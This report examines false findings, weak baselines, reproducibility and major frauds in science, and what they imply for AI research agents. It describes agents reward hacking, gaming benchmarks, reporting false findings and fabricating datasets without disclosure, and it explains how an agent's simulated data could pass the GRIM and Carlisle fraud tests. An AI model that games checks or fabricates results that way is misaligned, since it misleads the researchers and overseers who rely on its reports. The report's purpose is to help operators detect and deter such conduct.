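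Selection by users is much closer to Smaldino and McElreath's model, because the agents don't have to learn anything. In the tests by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6.1-Sol reported false findings more often than Claude Opus 5.5. A user who tried both on her own data and kept whichever reported findings more often would tend to choose GPT-6.1-Sol. If enough users did the same, false findings would become more common even though no agent had changed and nobody had meant to cheat.

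### Selection experiments with agents

Pilgrim and colleagues created a selection process of this second kind. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. The copies differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When a copy went bankrupt, they replaced it with a new copy that used a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable copies.

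In one market, wrong answers cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, errors were free but each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote cost one unit. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The prompts that survived there contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", and the model is bad at long multiplication when it cannot write out its working. Neither the copies nor the model that reworded the prompts was given the market's rules or any feedback.

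Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a market with no selection, in which copies left at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that rewording alone tends to make prompts more thorough, a tendency that selection for cheapness overcame.

The token market resembles the simulated field fairly closely, because writing out the working takes effort that nobody rewards. The collapse was much faster than in the simulation, taking about 50 replacements in a population of 20, or two and a half turnovers. But the experiment used one model and an easily checked task, and the designers chose not to penalise errors. Some users of research agents will check the results, and their choices would work more like the first market.

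A developer's experiment on research agents had a more encouraging result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites its own scaffold. Over eight days it produced 100 versions of an agent and kept a new version only if it beat the best so far. Each version could see one set of scores while it worked on its tasks, but the system used a different, hidden set to select versions. Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking, a form of specification gaming, on a type of programming task not used in the selection. The rate fell from 55 per cent to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

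Selection for performance therefore doesn't always select for cheating. This may be because the run selected on hidden scores, so a trick that raised only the visible score gained an agent nothing. But no comparison run selected on visible scores, and the figures come from a single run by a company testing its own product. A rate of 32 per cent is also still high. Such tricks can be very common when agents repeatedly improve code against a visible measure. An early version of *SpecBench* (2026) found that 73.8 per cent of the optimisations on one benchmark, and 46.8 per cent on another, raised the measured score without improving performance on the real task.

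A rising average can also hide losses. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agents produced by such improvement loops. Every agent had gained the ability to do some tasks and lost the ability to do others, and most gains in reliability made the agent more expensive to run. None of these experiments tracked false discoveries in research over successive generations of agents, so the claim that selection will make research agents less truthful is still an inference, though the market experiment makes it a reasonable one.

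### Faster selection, with someone in charge

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model in which an agent produces several variants of itself in each generation, and an evaluator picks the best for further learning. More variants always speed up adaptation. If the evaluator's target differs from the true goal, the agent therefore reaches the wrong target sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. In research, the correction might not come until other people try to use the findings. The work is purely theoretical and assumes a fixed evaluator.

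Speed may also weaken the protection that Stewart and Plotkin found. In their model, choosing hypotheses carefully gives researchers an advantage because it raises the yield of each study. If an agent can test another hypothesis with almost no time or effort, deciding which one to test becomes slow by comparison, and testing everything may work better. Nobody seems to have checked this for agents.

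Selection among agents can also reduce variety. In eight of the ten runs of Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, every surviving prompt descended from a single ancestor, which never happened in the market without selection. Models from different companies already resemble each other to some extent. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers proposed similar hypotheses when given the same scientific questions. A scientific field usually has some laboratories that keep their old methods and disagree with everyone else, which can expose errors. A field that relied on a few closely related agents would have less of this disagreement.

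On the other hand, a developer can change what reinforcement learning rewards, or which version of an agent a company keeps, without persuading thousands of hiring committees. A developer can also measure an agent's false-positive rate directly by running it many times on simulated data with no real effects, whereas Smaldino and colleagues' model had to assume that funders knew this rate for laboratories. The developer could then reject any version above a threshold, as the modified lottery does with laboratories. With a threshold of 30 per cent, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol would both have failed under the instructions that Gunsilius and colleagues gave them. Agents might learn to recognise such tests, so the developer would have to vary them and keep them out of training.

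This control does not extend to users, who still choose pipelines by whatever they can see. Developers can also lose some of it if they let a system change how it is evaluated. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most self-improving agents still work towards a fixed criterion, but some newer systems revise the evaluator along with the agent. The developer of such a system would also need to check the evaluator against results that the system cannot alter.

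## How much reported progress in machine learning disappeared against a fair baseline?

A new method in machine learning counts as progress if it scores higher than a baseline, the existing method its inventors compare it with. The gain is the difference between the two scores, and the inventors have much more reason to improve their own method's score than the baseline's. If they spend months refining their method and an afternoon setting up the baseline, part of the gain comes from the difference in effort. Since 2009, other researchers have repeated many such comparisons on more equal terms, and in several fields most of the reported gain disappeared.

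### How a weak baseline creates progress

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, call a baseline weak when the comparison underestimates its performance. Most learning methods have settings that a researcher must choose before training, such as how fast the model learns. A baseline can be weak because the researcher tuned only her own method, trying 200 settings for it but copying the competitor's from an old paper. She might also give her method a larger network or a longer training run, and the extra computing power may then explain the gain. Or she might compare it with a method that others have already surpassed.

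Chance can also make a new method look better than its competitor. Training usually involves random numbers, which depend on a starting value called the seed, so two runs of the same method with different seeds get different scores. If a researcher reports the best of several runs of her own method but only a single run of the competitor, she will probably show a gain even when the methods are equally good.

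Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during training, for example because scans of one patient appear in both the training and test sets. It tends to help complex models more than simple ones, because complex models are better at memorising details, so it can make a complex new method look better than a simpler, older one.

### Re-evaluations from 2009 to 2024

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compiled search-engine scores on shared test collections from papers at two leading conferences, going back to 1998. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, yet the scores showed little sign of rising over the decade. Each paper could truthfully report an improvement because its baseline was weak, often worse than the median system in the evaluation for which the test collection was built.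 Only a handful of new methods beat the best systems from those original evaluations.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) used an automatic search to tune older and newer language models equally thoroughly. The LSTM, a design from 1997, outperformed the newer ones. On a standard test of newspaper text, it reached a perplexity of 58.3, compared with a published 65.4 for a newer design. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

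Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural methods from top conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

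Metric learning trains a model to judge how similar two images are. Papers in the field had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared old and new methods using the same network and the same tuning, and kept the test data out of the tuning. Under these conditions, the improvement over the years was marginal at best.

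Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) studied leakage in sciences that use machine learning. According to McGreivy and Hakim, the study drew on 22 articles from 17 fields, which had analysed reproducibility problems in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

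McGreivy and Hakim studied partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid vary in space and time. Many papers claim that a neural network solves these equations faster than a standard numerical solver. McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. First, the two methods must be equally accurate or take equally long, because a standard solver also runs faster when a less accurate answer is acceptable. Second, the standard solver must be an efficient one for the equation being solved.

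McGreivy and Hakim searched for every paper on fluid-related equations that compared speeds, leaving out one type of network that specialists already knew to be slower. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster, and 60 of those 76 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule for a fair comparison. When they were unsure whether a paper had broken a rule, they often gave it the benefit of the doubt. The papers that broke no rules tended to report smaller gains.

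They then reran ten results, mostly from highly cited papers, against a stronger baseline, and the standard solver won in seven. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the one in the paper. The most cited paper had claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000 times. Its network still beat the stronger baseline, but was at most about ten times faster.

Against a fair baseline, a series of small improvements that researchers had mistaken for progress disappeared. Machine learning as a whole still advanced. Language models improved greatly soon after Melis and colleagues' tests, thanks to another new design, the transformer.

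### Reasoning models and a leaderboard

The problem continues in research on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. One of the tests, AIME'24, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

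Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since a score based on independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation much above 9 points. Even 5 points is a lot when some of the original papers relied on a single run. Changing the hardware moved scores by up to 8 per cent, and changing how randomly the model chose words moved them by up to 15 per cent.

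The gains reported for recent methods on models with 1.5 billion parameters all fell within the range of the unimproved model's chance variation. Under standard conditions, reinforcement learning produced little or no significant improvement in models already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning also did markedly worse on the following year's exam, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to the old one. The gains from training on worked examples did hold up. The tests covered models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from early 2025, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning in the much larger models that leading companies build.

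A leaderboard can mislead in the same way when companies choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but even if 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above their average by chance.

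### Rerunning the papers of ICML 2026

Checking whether a paper's own code produces the numbers it reports is a more basic test than checking whether its comparisons are fair. In July 2026 SAI Labs, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an attempt to do this for all 168 oral papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, which were the top 0.7 per cent of 23,918 submissions. AI agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded its code, models and data, reran the experiments where they could, and compared the results with those reported.

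According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), the agents completed 105 full reproductions. They reproduced more than 40 per cent of a paper's claims for 34 papers, and more than 80 per cent for only eight. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Either way, fewer than one paper in ten passed 80 per cent.

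The agents reproduced 28 to 30 per cent of the claims in the median paper, counting experiments that they never ran, stopped early or could not fit on their hardware as failures. Excluding those experiments raises the median to between 42 and 50 per cent, so a good part of the reported failure reflects limits on what the agents could run. The agents may also have made mistakes, and Qazinform reports that researchers warn AI systems can miss real problems and flag accurate results.

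Other failures clearly came from the papers themselves. Some code did not run, some files were missing, and four papers relied on models that are no longer available. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but its released version trained 6.31 per cent.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised a larger and looser effort the same summer. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers, and 266 papers (12 per cent) reproduced fully. The judge also found at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which suggests that a single failed attempt to reproduce a paper is weak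 evidence against it.

Neither effort aimed to detect weak baselines. If a paper compares a tuned method with an untuned baseline, its results will still reproduce as long as its code works correctly.

### The best of 1,000 useless variants

Suppose an agent invents variants of a method, none of which is truly better than the baseline. Scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The agent runs the baseline and each variant once, then reports the best-scoring variant.

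If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 lies 2.51 above, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above. The single baseline run is as likely to land above the mean as below it, so the expected gain is 0.5 times these numbers. With n variants, the chance of reporting some gain is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 runs, including the baseline's, is equally likely to score highest.

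| Variants tried | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Apparent gain | Chance that the best variant beats the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 points | 99.9% |

Going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds less than 0.4 points to the gain from seed luck. If an agent reported a 3-point gain here, luck would be an unlikely explanation, and one would check for leakage, an untuned baseline or a real improvement. But the gain from luck grows in proportion to the noise. With the 5-point standard deviation at the low end of Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, ten useless variants would produce an apparent gain of 7.7 points.

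If the agent averages ten seeds for every variant, the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.16 points and the apparent gain from trying 100 variants falls from 1.25 to 0.40 points. Choosing the winner first and then rerunning it and the baseline with new seeds takes less compute. The expected gain in that second comparison is zero, which matches the true gain, but new seeds cannot remove the bias from reusing one test set.

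In a real search, some variants will be slightly better than the baseline and others slightly worse. Suppose their true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The best-scoring of 100 variants will appear to beat the baseline by about 1.40 points, of which only 0.28 are real. The real share is a fifth because the variance of the true gains is a fifth of the variance of the measured gains (0.0625 / 0.3125).

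### How far to believe an agent's claimed improvement

An agent's report that it has beaten the baseline means little to a reader who doesn't know how many variants it tried. If it tried 100 variants with one run each, it would report a gain 99 times in 100 even if none of them was any better than the baseline. After reading the report, her belief that the gain is real should therefore stay close to her prior estimate of how often such a search finds a real improvement.

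The failure rates in these re-evaluations (60 of 76 papers, six of seven methods) are not base rates for machine learning. Researchers often re-evaluate a field because its results look suspect, and a re-evaluation that finds nothing wrong is probably harder to publish.

Some studies chose their papers on other grounds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* started with 30 highly cited studies and set aside eight that needed inaccessible data or hardware. Of the other 22, six reproduced fully and five partly. Among papers that shared both code and data, 86 per cent reproduced at least in part. AI as Normal Technology's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* cites a 2022 reproducibility challenge in which experts who had the code and data still could not reproduce over a third of the papers. These studies measured whether results could be reproduced, not whether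 the baselines were fair. Estimating how often baselines are weak would require drawing papers at random and retuning every competing method.

There is even less evidence about agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "no", based on early evidence. David Africa, one of the experts who rejected the agents' papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. A low prior seems right for now when an agent claims an advance on an open question, but nobody can put a reliable number on it.

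### Making agents tune the baseline

Human researchers neglect baselines partly because tuning a competing method is tedious and can only make their own result look smaller. Tedium should matter much less for agents. In Hans and Bilionis (2026), *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, coding agents rebuilt the methods of four papers from the papers alone and matched all 158 target results. Four papers is a small sample, but it suggests agents could often rebuild a competing method even when its inventors never released the code.

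The other motive may carry over to AI agents. If an agent's reward depends on the gap between its method and the baseline, it gains nothing by tuning the baseline well. Its operator would have to require that it try the same number of settings for both, with the same computing power and number of seeds, and can check this in the trace log. An agent could still satisfy the rule by trying 200 bad settings for the baseline. To prevent that, the operator could give the baseline to a second agent and reward it for raising the baseline's score.

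Alternatively, someone else can set the baseline in advance. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers from leading conferences and removed each paper's proposed method. It kept the datasets, scoring code and baselines, and agents had to invent their own method. The agents cannot pick a weak baseline, but they inherit any weakness in the baselines that the human authors chose.

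Computing power will often cost more than the agent's labour. SAI Labs estimated that fully rerunning an ICML oral paper would cost a median of about $8,900, and Huxiu reports that 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each. For experiments of that size, tuning the baseline as thoroughly as the new method could roughly double the bill.

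## How did major scientific frauds grow, and what exposed them?

Some scientists have gone further than neglecting a baseline and have altered or invented their data, often for years and in dozens of papers. Employers, universities and a professional society investigated several of these cases and described how the frauds worked and how other people noticed them.

### Diederik Stapel's experiments in schools

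Stapel, a social psychologist, was dean of his faculty at Tilburg University in the Netherlands when three young researchers reported him in August 2011. Tilburg and his two former universities, Groningen and Amsterdam, each appointed a committee. The Tilburg committee's report, *Interim-rapportage inzake door prof. dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (Levelt, Groenhuijsen and Hagenaars, 2011), describes his usual method. He and a junior colleague would design an experiment together, often over several weeks. The colleague prepared the questionnaires, often drew up a table of the expected results, and put the materials in Stapel's car for delivery to a school. Stapel never ran the study, but a few weeks later he handed over a dataset that confirmed most of the predictions, and the colleague wrote the paper.

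Stapel kept everyone else away from the data. When colleagues asked to watch an experiment, he told them that the schools would deal only with him. When they asked for the completed questionnaires, he said that nobody had room to store them. When one young researcher kept asking for raw data, Stapel suggested that the requests cast doubt on the abilities of a renowned professor.

His methods seem to have grown bolder. The Groningen committee had the impression that between 2000 and 2006 he mostly manipulated data, for example by adding to a dataset when the first results disappointed him, although he also invented some datasets. At Tilburg he mostly invented data. The evidence for this escalation is not very strong, because the committees recovered less material from the earlier years.

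In their final report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012), the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees established fraud in 55 of Stapel's publications. The earliest confirmed case dates from 2004, according to Univers' *Levelt* (2012), so the proven fraud lasted about seven years. Levelt later wrote of serious evidence of fraud in ten more papers. The signs go back to 1996, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), but no original data survive from that period. The Amsterdam committee had to rely on improbable statistics, which it said did not amount to legal proof.

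Stapel admitted fraud in much of his research, but said through his lawyer that, as far as he could remember, he had committed none in Amsterdam. In a letter to the committees, he expressed shame but denied acting out of self-interest or trying to exploit young researchers.

Stapel's published results had looked suspicious for years. In some papers, the experimental treatment explained 85 or even 95 per cent of the variation in people's scores, compared with an average of 22 per cent in leading journals in his field. In one paper, the means from supposedly independent experiments were identical to four decimal places. When the committees' statisticians sorted participants by their scores, they could see where he had copied data from one experiment to another.

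Colleagues had noticed some of this, but many admired it. Levelt, Groenhuijsen and Hagenaars found that people called Stapel's results "too good to be true" and meant it as a compliment. Three other young researchers and two professors had raised doubts before the successful complaint, but nobody followed them up. The university's designated adviser for such complaints was its own rector, and a junior researcher was unlikely to approach the rector without firm proof.

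### Jan Hendrik Schön's identical noise

Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, published spectacular results on transistors and superconductors between 1998 and 2001. At his most productive, he published a paper about every eight days. After he announced a transistor made from a single molecule, other physicists looked more closely at his graphs. They found identical noise in different experiments, although random noise should differ with every measurement.

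Managers at Bell Labs had known of problems with Schön's work since the autumn of 2001 but put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*. They appointed a committee the following May, after learning of the similar figures. In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations involving 25 papers. The allegations concerned curves that Schön had reused to represent different materials or devices, data too precise for a real experiment, and results that contradicted known physics.

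The committee found that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases and called six others worrying, as Times Higher Education's *Bell Labs man guilty of fraud* (2002) reports. *Science* and *Nature* later withdrew 15 of his papers. Schön had not kept proper records, as Weiss noted in *Science News*, and no colleague had witnessed his most important results. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct. Schön admitted to mistakes but insisted that he had observed the effects he reported.

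### Yoshitaka Fujii's imaginary patients

Fujii, a Japanese anaesthesiologist, studied drugs that prevent nausea after surgery. Investigators for the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists concluded that he had faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011, as Dyer (2012) reported in *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers*. He had made up 126 of them entirely. The investigators examined 212 papers, could vouch for only three and could not decide about the other 37. According to Popular Science's *Japanese Anesthesiologist Completely Faked 172 Papers* (2012), he had listed some co-authors without consulting them and forged their signatures.

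Other anaesthesiologists had challenged Fujii's data in print in 2000, but he defended his results and went on publishing for another decade. The anaesthesiologist Christian Apfel also wrote to the American and Japanese drug regulators and to the Japanese society. Apfel told Retraction Watch that he received either no reply or a cursory acknowledgement (*Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii may challenge retraction record*, 2012).

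In March 2012 John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, published a statistical analysis of Fujii's trials. Nautilus' *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught* quotes his conclusion that the data contained "unnatural patterns". The editors of 23 journals then asked the institutions named in Fujii's papers to investigate, and the society reported its findings in June. By 2017 Fujii had more than 180 retractions, according to Retraction Watch (2017).

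### Two tests that need only the published numbers

Carlisle's method uses a trial's baseline table, which gives the average age, weight and other characteristics of each group before treatment. If patients are assigned to groups at random, these averages should differ slightly. People who invent such tables tend to make the groups too similar, because they underestimate how much groups differ by chance.

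Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients, whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The difference between the two average ages has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 years. The averages will fall within 0.2 years of each other about 8 per cent of the time. The probability that five unrelated characteristics all match this closely is 0.08⁵, or about three in a million.

Honest trials can also fail the test. Characteristics such as height and weight are related, so multiplying their probabilities exaggerates the evidence, and some trials deliberately balance their groups. Anyone who screens thousands of honest trials will find a few extreme tables by chance. The case against Fujii was much stronger than one based on a single odd table because the patterns recurred across many of his trials.

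The second test checks whether a reported average is possible. The statisticians in the Stapel inquiry made checks of this kind, and Nick Brown and James Heathers later devised a simple version called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). Suppose 25 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A total of 87 gives an average of 3.48 and 88 gives 3.52, so an average of 3.51 is impossible.

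With 25 people, only a quarter of two-decimal averages are possible, so an average typed in at random would fail the test three times in four. The test detects nothing with 100 people or more, because every two-decimal average is then possible. A failure may also come from a typing error or from people skipping the question, so the next step is to ask for the data.

GRIM would have missed much of Stapel's fraud. He often filled in scores for individual imaginary participants, and an average correctly calculated from whole-number scores always passes the test.

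### Francesca Gino and a disputed finding

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, whose simulations showed how a few flexible choices produce false findings, also investigate suspicious data on their blog, Data Colada. In 2021 they told Harvard Business School that they suspected fraud in four papers, published between 2012 and 2020, co-authored by Francesca Gino, a professor there who studied dishonesty. In one spreadsheet, some rows were out of order. A file in which Excel records the order of its calculations suggested that someone had moved participants from one experimental condition to another.

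Harvard investigated Francesca Gino for 18 months before the allegations against her became public, according to Poets&Quants' *Harvard Business School Will Make Its Investigation Report On Francesca Gino Public* (2024). *Harvard Business School's Damning Unsealed Report On Francesca Gino* (Byrne, 2024) reports that a three-member committee found her guilty of misconduct by "a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that misconduct was more likely than not. The Stapel committees used a stricter standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Harvard committee recommended her dismissal, and journals have retracted all four papers at issue.

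Gino denies ever falsifying data and argued to the committee that someone else could have been responsible. The Harvard Crimson reports that her lawsuit against Harvard and the three bloggers accuses the committee of ignoring evidence in her favour. Both sides therefore agree that the data may have been tampered with, and much of the dispute is about who had access to the data.

### The paper that MIT disowned

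In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper claimed that teams using the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* says the result "floored" professors in the field. The technology site Evotek, a less reliable source, reports that a computer scientist then brought doubts about the tool to MIT professors.

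MIT began a confidential review in February 2025. That May, it stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the source or validity of the data. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, had reported concerns and publicly agreed with that conclusion. MIT referred to misconduct but withheld the review's outcome, citing student privacy law, so it is not clear from the statement exactly what Toner-Rodgers did. He had not followed MIT's instruction to request the paper's withdrawal.

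This case lasted only about six months and involved one paper that no journal had accepted. But economists had already discussed the paper widely, and Acemoglu and Autor spoke publicly about it because it was influencing projections of how AI would affect science.

### Which patterns could recur in agents?

Stapel's case fits a common account of fraud, in which scientists begin by altering real data to improve their results, get used to it and eventually stop collecting any data. The other cases provide little support for this account. The number of papers Fujii made up is not evidence of how he started, and one paper from Toner-Rodgers cannot show a trend.

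Gradual moral drift also requires a person to remember the first breach and find the next one easier. An agent that starts each project with no memory of the last one cannot drift between projects in this way, but it can fabricate on its first project. The AI Scientist v2 had no history of smaller faults when it generated new datasets and left this out of some of its papers. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on minor lapses as an early warning. Something like drift could still occur if an agent keeps notes between projects, or if developers reward small embellishments and train the next version on the results.

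Sole control of the data was much more consistent across these cases. Stapel collected the data alone, Schön made his key measurements without witnesses, and Fujii made up his patients, so nobody else saw them. An agent that gathers data, analyses them and writes the paper has the same opportunity to fabricate results, whether or not it has anything like ambition.

After the Stapel affair, Levelt, Groenhuijsen and Hagenaars recommended that every psychology doctorate at Tilburg have at least two supervisors and that researchers keep raw data, including completed questionnaires, for at least five years. An operator of an AI agent can go further by keeping a copy of the supplied data that is read-only to the agent and having a separate program rerun the final analysis on it. This would expose an agent that had swapped the dataset for an easier one, but it would not help when the agent's task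 is to produce the data.

Results that people hoped for also seem to have received less scrutiny. Stapel's colleagues praised his experimental skill and blamed themselves when they failed to repeat his findings. Fujii is a partial exception, since American doctors apparently ignored his advice to triple the dose of one drug. People who rate an agent's work during training could make the same mistake of checking welcome results too little. If they cannot see how the agent obtained a positive result, they reward an invented one as much as a real one.

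The whistleblowers at Tilburg took a considerable risk because their careers depended on Stapel's department. A trace log can provide similar inside evidence, such as whether an agent ran an experiment at all, without putting anyone at risk. The software that executes the agent's commands has to write the log, because an agent's own account is no better as evidence than Stapel's descriptions of his schools. A second agent could read the log and report anything odd, but a copy of the same model might accept the same bad explanations.

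Someone also has to act on the warning. People had noticed problems in the work of Stapel, Schön and Fujii months or years before anyone opened a formal investigation, and reviewers had let the papers through. More complete logs will not shorten that delay if operators dismiss the first anomalies as sloppiness, as managers at Bell Labs did.

Statistical forensics may work less well on agents than on people. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees pointed out that Stapel's crude way of filling in numbers was almost certain to leave traces, unlike more sophisticated fabrication. An agent that writes a plausible table directly may leave such traces too. But an agent can easily write a program that simulates 100 patients, assigns them to groups at random and calculates the averages. The results will pass GRIM, and usually Carlisle's test, because the averages come from whole-number answers and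 the groups differ by chance. The agent could still make Schön's mistake by using the same random seed twice, which would give two experiments identical noise.

Realistic numbers offer less protection against checks on whether the work could have happened. Levelt, Groenhuijsen and Hagenaars noted that some of Stapel's experiments required buckets of water at constant temperatures, which a school could hardly have managed in a classroom. An operator can compare an agent's claims with the computing time it used. If the agent reports a training run that should take six hours, but the log records only four minutes of processor use, the operator has reason to doubt the result even if every number in the paper looks right.

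## Do reputation and punishment deter misconduct, and can anything take their place for agents?

Stapel, Schön and Fujii lost their reputations when their misconduct was exposed, and universities and journals hope that such examples keep other scientists honest. Whether the examples work depends on how often cheats get caught and on what happens to them afterwards.

### When misconduct pays

The standard theory of deterrence comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more that way than from any other use of their time. In its simplest form, this means that misconduct pays when

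gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a researcher expects a fabricated result to bring her $50,000 in extra salary. She puts the chance of getting caught at 2 per cent, and getting caught would cost her a career worth $1 million. The expected penalty is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000, so she expects to gain $30,000 by fabricating. Her university could remove the profit by raising the chance of detection above 5 per cent or the penalty above $2.5 million.

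In theory, doubling the chance of being caught deters someone who cares only about the average outcome as much as doubling the punishment does. Becker showed that the cheapest policy would then be to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely severely, because catching people costs money.

In practice the university can't do this, because a $2.5 million penalty exceeds the $1 million career the researcher has to lose. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is severe. A university committee might similarly hesitate to end a colleague's career, so a harsher penalty can make it less likely that detected misconduct is punished at all. People who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of detection than to an equal percentage increase in the penalty, while people who dislike risk respond more to the penalty. Becker cited data on seven serious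 crimes suggesting that offenders tend to enjoy risk.

### What exposure costs a scientist

Formal sanctions come from journals, funders and employers. *A scoping review of the literature featuring research ethics and research integrity* found 141 cases with recorded sanctions. Journals had retracted papers in 45.4 per cent of these cases, and funders had barred the researcher from applying for funding in 35.5 per cent.

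Other scientists also rely less on the person's work. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied 1,737 authors who each had one paper retracted. It compared their earlier papers with others in the same field that had been cited at the same rate until the retraction. When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, the earlier papers received on average 6.9 per cent fewer citations a year than the matched papers, and 12.5 per cent fewer after five years. The loss per paper was small, but each author had about 26 earlier papers, which together lost nearly as many citations a year as the retracted paper itself.

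Authors who reported the error themselves suffered no significant loss of citations to their earlier work. Colleagues may have rewarded their honesty, or their mistakes may have been more innocent. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found a similar average loss of about 10 per cent. Eminent scientists lost more than others after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes.

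A retraction can also end a career. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) followed researchers whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9 per cent had stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Researchers within three years of their first publication were much more likely to stop. Researchers with a retraction also stopped publishing earlier than matched colleagues without one, and the gap was larger when the retraction attracted more public attention. The sample includes everyone named on the papers, so some of the junior people who left had probably done nothing wrong.

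Stern, Casadevall and colleagues (2014), in *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications*, studied people whom the US Office of Research Integrity had found guilty of misconduct. Of 44 faculty members who had published in the three years before the finding, 24 published nothing in the three years after it. In a second search that could follow people to new employers, median output fell by 91.8 per cent. Funding from the National Institutes of Health fell by 70.5 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and some of these people would have retired or slowed down anyway, but such large falls can hardly be normal. A few people continued to publish as much as before.

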